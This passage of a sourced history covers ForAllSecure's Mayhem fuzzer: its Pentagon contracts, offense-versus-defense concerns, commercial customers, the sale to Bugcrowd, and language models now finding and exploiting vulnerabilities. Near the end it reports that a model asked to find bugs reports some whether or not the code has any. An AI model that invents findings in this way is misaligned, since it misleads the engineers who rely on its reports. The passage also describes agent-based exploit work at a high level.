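He also had a personal reason. As a young professor, he had spent four weeks every summer visiting military sites, including nuclear submarines, on a program run by DARPA and a defense research institute. He liked working on physical machines that their owners meant to keep for decades.

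Brumley was open about the difficulties. Startups have little time to deal with federal purchasing rules, and he credited DIU with guiding the company through them. He called Mayhem 0.4, an early version, "terrible in more than one dimension". The military often wanted Mayhem on its own closed networks, partly because a list of flaws in a weapon can be classified, while companies often used rented computers. Supporting both took perhaps 20 percent longer. Brumley told Eversden, a reporter for the defense site C4ISRNET, that the contest machine had only needed to work for its developers, but the product had to work at many unfamiliar sites. The company also added tutorials for users.

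His statement that military work came before commercial customers is hard to reconcile with CyberScoop's 2017 report that he was already supplying several prominent American technology firms. They may have been trying Mayhem without paying much for it. Federal records show that the company prepared early to deal with the government. *Forallsecure*, a page on HigherGov, which compiles these records, dates the company's founding to February 27, 2012, and its federal registration to March 2, four days later. Registration is also normal for companies seeking research grants, so it does not prove that the founders already planned to sell to the military.

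### The 2020 contract

Having many separate buyers also slowed the company down. DIU aims to finish a prototype within 12 to 24 months, but in March 2020, nearly three years after Voltron began, Doubleday found that Voltron was still a prototype. People in several weapon programs liked the tools, but DIU was still looking for programs willing to pay for a production contract. Quimby said that the small teams who valued the tools could have trouble convincing their superiors, because DIU was offering to find more issues for people who "already have a huge backlog of issues they know about".

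The budget process caused further delay. Mike Madsen, DIU's deputy director, explained that the armed services begin planning their budgets more than a year before the Pentagon sends its request to Congress. If a trial succeeds ahead of schedule, there may be no money for the next step, and the technology can go out of date or the company can fail in the meantime.

ForAllSecure received its production contract on April 23, 2020, seven weeks after Doubleday's article. A company spokesperson told Eversden that the contract ran for five years. The Defense Innovation Unit gives the ceiling as $45 million and names the Test Resource Management Center, a Pentagon office responsible for testing facilities, as the partner taking over after the prototype stage. The headline of the company's announcement, ForAllSecure (2020), called it a "$45 Million Contract", though the text said "up to" that amount.

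The ceiling did not commit the military to spending that much. DIU's report lists several contracts of this kind, including one with a $100 million ceiling that followed a $2 million prototype. ForAllSecure's ceiling was almost as large as DIU's research budget for that year, so most of the money would have had to come from the units that wanted Mayhem.

The announcement named four users: the Air Force's 96th Cyberspace Test Group and 90th Cyberspace Operations Squadron; the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships; and the Army's C5ISR Center, which works on communications, computers and surveillance. Eversden reported that all four had worked with the company throughout the trial. Neither the announcement nor his article describes what they tested, beyond a general reference to software in weapon systems. The company later claimed in a case study that more than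 a dozen military organizations used Mayhem, but did not list them.

### Offers from abroad and the question of attack

The governments of China and Israel both offered ForAllSecure contracts after the 2016 contest, according to the article on Packet Storm. Brumley told CyberScoop in 2017 that he had turned down a handful of foreign military organizations that had approached the company. These may have been the same offers. He later told Brett that the company had received a lot of interest from the Pentagon and from abroad, but that most of it "revolved around offense". He said the company wanted to protect computers, not become "an offense company". These accounts do not quote any of the foreign governments or describe what they wanted Mayhem to do.

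ForAllSecure could refuse to build weapons, but it had less control over how customers used its product. A unit searches for unknown flaws in much the same way whether it is testing its own software or an enemy's. Once it finds a flaw, it can have it fixed or keep it secret and use it. Mayhem can work on binaries and prove that a flaw is real, which is useful for both purposes. Brumley told Brett that the company aimed to show customers "an actual exploit" for every problem it reported.

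CyberScoop reported that the 2017 contract listed only defensive uses, but added that the technology could also be used for attack. Brumley wrote on the ForAllSecure blog that the 2020 contract was open to any military or intelligence organization. The name of the 90th Cyberspace Operations Squadron suggests that the unit does more than test equipment, but not necessarily that it carries out attacks, since cyberspace operations include defense. DIU's annual report quotes Shawn Turskey, a former executive director of Cyber Command, calling Voltron "one of the most important things our nation is doing in cyber", but does not explain what the command did with it.

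None of these accounts describes an American unit using Mayhem to prepare an attack. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, because a unit that found a useful flaw in an adversary's software would have good reason to keep it secret.

### After the five years

DIU's report and the company's announcement give the ceiling of the 2020 contract but not how much the military spent. The contract's five-year term ended in April 2025, and it is unclear whether the military renewed it.

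In September 2025 the Missile Defense Agency awarded ForAllSecure a separate two-year research contract worth $1,974,601, under a program that reserves money for small businesses. HigherGov's contract record, *HQ086025CE022* (2025), lists a single bidder and estimates that the money pays for about five full-time staff. The agency has committed the full amount, so this figure is firmer than the $45 million ceiling. The project's title refers to automatically finding and describing software vulnerabilities.

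According to the University of Virginia's *Enhancing VMF*, the Test Resource Management Center considers fuzzing a high priority for military systems and is funding several groups to develop another fuzzer, the Vader Modular Fuzzer. The university's project with two partners received $4.41 million for work from December 2025 to December 2027, more than twice the value of ForAllSecure's missile defense contract. The center may still use Mayhem, but it no longer relies on Mayhem alone.

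## Commercial customers, the sale to Bugcrowd and Avgerinos's later work, 2019–2026

ForAllSecure sought commercial customers while its military trial was still under way. ForAllSecure (2022) dated its first commercial product to 2020, but Bugcrowd (2025), after buying the company, put the launch in 2019. The difference may come from ForAllSecure's early access program, in which large companies making cars, electronics and internet-connected devices tried unfinished versions as design partners.

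By 2021 the company had two products. Mastilak called them Mayhem for Code, which descended from the contest machine, and Mayhem for API, which tested the connections between programs.

### Testing every change

Mayhem for Code accepts a binary or a Docker image (a package containing a program and everything it needs to run) and sends the program thousands of inputs a minute. According to Bugcrowd's *Savant Forge* (2026), a data sheet for the current version, the tool groups crashes that come from the same bug, scores each bug by urgency and keeps the input that triggered it. Developers can rerun that input to check that the bug has not returned.

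Bugcrowd says these saved inputs demonstrate "exploitability". But a crash alone is not proof of that, as the Debian experiment had shown.

Software companies may change their programs many times a day, and an automated pipeline usually builds and tests each new version. Mayhem runs as one step in that pipeline. When a developer submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before it joins the main code, Mayhem for API tests the changed version and posts the results as comments on the request. Security staff see the same results without running a scan themselves.

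An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program can send to another, such as a phone app's request to a shop's server for a customer's orders. Mayhem for API reads a formal description of those requests and generates large numbers of them. According to Bugcrowd's *Savant Probe* (2026), the tool looks for server crashes, slow responses, behavior that departs from the description, and common security flaws such as SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command.

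Security Boulevard's *Using Mayhem for API to fuzz allthebots.com* (2021) describes a developer who ran the tool against an API for 30 seconds. Without a login, the tool could reach only two of the addresses that accept requests, but it still found a request that reliably crashed the server. The developer had expected the server to return some error messages and keep running. Because the server was slow to restart, the crash was a possible security problem as well as a nuisance.

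Bugcrowd advertises both tools with the claim that fuzzing combined with symbolic execution finds twice as many bugs as fuzzing alone, but it does not describe the test behind this figure. It is also unclear how the claim applies to the API tool, because symbolic execution needs the program itself, while a tool that tests a live server from outside receives only the server's replies. In 2021 Mastilak called Mayhem for API simply a fuzzer.

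### Cloudflare and other customers

The best-documented commercial use was at Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects other companies' websites. According to the article on Packet Storm, Cloudflare security engineer David Haynes tried Mayhem in late 2019 on software that resizes images. He gave it several sample photos, which it altered repeatedly until it produced images that crashed the software. This exposed a bug that could have disrupted paying customers' websites. Haynes described one of the images as "pure gibberish", a mass of gray and black pixels, but would not share it because he considered it a security risk.

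By June 2020 Cloudflare had made Mayhem a standard part of its security tools. Haynes explained that few companies used fuzzing because most fuzzers had to be carefully adapted to each program. Mayhem needed less adaptation, so Cloudflare could use it more routinely. His account is better evidence for the product than ForAllSecure's advertising, since he had used Mayhem on real software and was speaking to a reporter. He did not say how many other bugs it had found.

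Mayhem also found flaws in software from organizations that had not hired ForAllSecure to look for them. In the fall of 2019, two of the company's interns earned a reward from Netflix for reporting a flaw that Mayhem had found in software for sending video from a phone to a television. Early in 2020, Mayhem found another flaw in OpenWRT, which runs on millions of networking devices.

Brumley told Brett that the games platform Roblox had called Mayhem the first security tool its developers chose to use, whereas most such tools are forced on them. He said his best customers were companies like Roblox and Cloudflare, for which an outage is as serious as data theft. That would explain why they valued Mayhem even when it could not prove that a bug was exploitable, since a crash that takes a service offline costs them money whether or not an attacker caused it.

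In March 2022 ForAllSecure said it had more than 100 customers. It had introduced a free plan the year before but did not say how many customers were paying. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd acquires AI security startup Mayhem to fuse hacker ingenuity* (2025) listed the consultancy Deloitte, the drug maker Roche and the electric car maker Rivian among the company's customers.

### Investors and the change of sales method

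ForAllSecure raised $15 million in its first large funding round, led by the venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates (NEA), while Mayhem was still in early access. In March 2022 it raised another $21 million from investors led by NEA and Koch Disruptive Technologies, part of Koch Industries. The company and SecurityWeek's *Application Security Firm ForAllSecure Raises $21 Million* both gave its total funding as $36 million.

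When Bugcrowd bought the company, however, SiliconANGLE reported a total of $38 million over three rounds. Brett had already used that figure in the title of his podcast episode. The extra $2 million may be the DARPA prize, which was the same amount, counted as a first round, or a small investment that the company left out of its own total. The two rounds the company announced add up to exactly $36 million, so that is the safer figure for money from investors.

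At first ForAllSecure relied on a professional sales team, which called people who had filled in a form on its website. Brumley told Brett that this was "mildly effective" and brought in very large contracts that took a long time to complete. Even when a manager wanted Mayhem, the employees who had to set it up were sometimes too busy.

The company then began letting people try Mayhem without talking to a salesperson. Rebert announced a free plan for Mayhem for API on the product-launch site Product Hunt, which dates the launch to 2021. The plan allowed up to 50 scans a month and was meant for small teams and solo developers, according to Product Hunt's *Mayhem by ForAllSecure*. Brumley said free access also shortened trials at large companies, because their engineers had often used Mayhem already. ForAllSecure's own engineers liked the change because they could finally see people using what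 they had built.

But many of the eager new users had no budget. Under the old method, the company knew that a manager had money but had to find employees with time. Now some users opened several accounts to get around the limits of the free version, and Brumley was unsure whether to charge them or count their interest as a success. His board looked first at annual recurring revenue, the yearly income from subscriptions, but he gave Brett no figure for it. He did say that the number of customers was roughly doubling every year and that he didn't think any had reduced their use.

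### The renaming and the sale

ForAllSecure changed its name to Mayhem Security in October 2024, according to AppSec Santa, a website about security tools. By 2025 it had two more products. One, Dynamic SBOM, worked with a program's software bill of materials, the list of its components. It monitored the program as it ran to identify which components were used, so that developers could remove the others. The second product was a set of training environments for companies that build large language models.

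Bugcrowd announced on November 4, 2025, that it had bought Mayhem Security, but did not disclose the terms. Bugcrowd organizes outside hackers to look for flaws in its customers' systems. It planned to use Mayhem to test software during development and have the hackers attack it after release. Brumley told Pandagle in *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer* that people make leaps of intuition while Mayhem "mathematically reasons", and that he wanted to combine the two.

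All 11 employees joined Bugcrowd, according to CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing*. That is a small staff for a company that had raised $36 million and promised in 2022 to spend part of its latest round on hiring. The Missile Defense Agency contract, with work for about five people, could have occupied nearly half of them. Commercial growth had probably fallen short of the company's plans. The sale price is undisclosed, so it is unclear whether the investors lost money.

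The announcement said that Mayhem found, validated and fixed API vulnerabilities "with 100% accuracy". Bugcrowd's *Mayhem API Security* (2025), a sales data sheet from the same month, made the weaker claim of "low false positives", meaning few false alarms.

Bugcrowd also named only Brumley and Avgerinos as the founders, leaving out Rebert without explanation. CyberScoop repeated the two names, while SiliconANGLE was more careful and referred to researchers "including" them. In 2021, when he was the company's head of innovation, Rebert still presented himself as a co-founder.

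### Mayhem inside Bugcrowd

Bugcrowd kept the Mayhem name at first but was using new names by June 2026. *Savant*, a blog post by Bugcrowd's chief executive, Dave Gerry, lists the changes.

| Product | Name before the change | Savant name |
|---|---|---|
| Tests programs | Mayhem Code Security | Savant Forge |
| Tests live APIs | Mayhem API Security | Savant Probe |
| Observes components in running software | Mayhem Dynamic SBOM | Savant Runtime |

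Savant is Bugcrowd's brand for all its AI features, several of which existed before it bought Mayhem. One newer product, Savant Pathseeker, uses AI agents to attack customers' web applications continuously and prove which flaws are exploitable. Bugcrowd (2026) says Pathseeker runs on leading AI models with skills added by its own specialists, and does not mention Mayhem technology, though the two products sound similar. Pathseeker opened to early users in July, with general release planned for later in the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026).

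The training environments have a clearer connection to Mayhem Security. When Bugcrowd (2026) launched them as a separate product on May 21, it said they used Mayhem Security's technology. They are for reinforcement learning, in which an AI model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts to score better next time. Each environment contains a real flaw in open-source software. The model has to find the flaw, trigger it, work out whether an attacker could exploit it, and then repair it. The system scores every step.

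This work suits Mayhem's history because a score is useful only if a computer can check the answer, and the team had spent years building programs that could tell whether an input caused a crash and whether a patch broke anything else. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026) described the launch as aiming the same tools at the laboratories that build AI models. Bugcrowd says it has hundreds of thousands of environments and that leading model developers already use them, but it does not name the developers or report how much their models improved.

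It also released a test of how well AI models write exploits. *ExploitBench* (2026) covers 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and divides the path from a bug to a complete exploit into 16 stages. V8 has stack canaries and ASLR, two of the defenses that AEG could not bypass in 2010, along with newer ones. The publicly available models generally stalled partway, but an unreleased model used 18 of the 41 bugs to run code of its choice. Because the bugs were already known, the results don't measure skill at finding them.

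### Wang's criticism, six years later

The 2026 data sheet for Savant Forge includes Windows binaries, so Mayhem's old restriction to Linux has gone.

Ruoyu Wang raised more fundamental objections in 2020. He doubted that such tools could understand a program's purpose or cope with complex software. In an article available on Packet Storm, he said that automation "doesn't know when it's hitting a barrier" and should ask a person for help at that point. He also said that many of the hard problems were "nowhere close to being solved". He was working on CHESS, a DARPA program that aimed to build tools that would ask for such help.

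This judgment was reasonable for the tools available in 2020 but is now out of date, mainly because of language models. Their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic also spent six months searching important software projects with its Claude models and collected more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities.

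In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the security team at Cloudflare, the early Mayhem customer, reports running Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on more than 50 of the company's code repositories. When the model identified a possible flaw, it wrote and ran a small program to trigger it, then revised its approach if the program failed. It could also combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, using reasoning that the team compared to a senior researcher's. Other models found many of the same bugs but often failed to produce a working exploit.

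The model searched without focus when simply asked to find flaws, so Cloudflare divided the work among agents, each a copy of the model with its own task. One agent first mapped the software and noted where data from outsiders could enter. About 50 others then searched in parallel, each for one kind of flaw in one place. A separate agent tried to disprove every finding, and for flaws in shared code, more agents checked whether an outside attacker could reach the flaw.

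This setup partly answers Wang. The searching agents flagged areas they had not covered thoroughly, and the system sent those areas back for another pass, so the software had at least some ability to identify gaps in its search. The code also included the systems that run and control Cloudflare's network, the kind of complex internet service that Wang had thought such tools could do little with.

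Cloudflare found that a language model asked to look for bugs will report some "whether the code has any or not". When the team let the model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. Mayhem had used regression tests to guard against this in 2016, and Brumley told Pandagle that "Don't break stuff" was the lesson he still took from the contest.

People have also become the slowest part of the process. Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates by hand. Finding some flaws still requires knowing what a program is for. Brumley gave the example of a shop that creates a link for sending someone a gift. The code may work perfectly, but if the buyer posts the link on social media, any stranger can claim the gift. Braden Russell, Bugcrowd's chief technology officer, went further in July 2026, saying that there were critical vulnerabilities "that automation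 and AI simply can't find". Bugcrowd has a commercial reason to say this because it sells access to human hackers, just as Anthropic has one to publicize what its models can do.

Neither Anthropic nor Cloudflare attributes these advances to Mayhem. If anything, the advances have made Mayhem less distinctive, because ForAllSecure's main selling point was that it proved every problem it reported, and language models can now often supply that proof.

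### Avgerinos's posts

Avgerinos was ForAllSecure's vice president of engineering by May 2021. He is now vice president of AI engineering at Bugcrowd, where Brumley is chief AI and science officer, according to Bugcrowd's *An Experienced Leadership Team*. His biography there describes him as co-creator of Mayhem's core technologies and credits him with four patents, but does not describe his work at Bugcrowd. Leading the training environments would fit his title, though Bugcrowd has not said that he does.

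Avgerinos's own page lists his current post as assistant professor in the informatics department of the University of Athens. It describes ForAllSecure as past work and mentions the company's sale to Bugcrowd, but not his job there. Bugcrowd's biography of him doesn't mention the university. He probably holds both posts, much as Brumley ran ForAllSecure while remaining a professor at Carnegie Mellon, but one page could be out of date.

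His page is mostly for students. He invites them to propose thesis projects, warns that his time is limited and says he prefers "practice over theory". The three papers he selects date from 2010 to 2014, before the DARPA contest. He has said little in public about the sale or about AI systems that find vulnerabilities. Bugcrowd's announcements of the purchase and the training environments quote Brumley instead.
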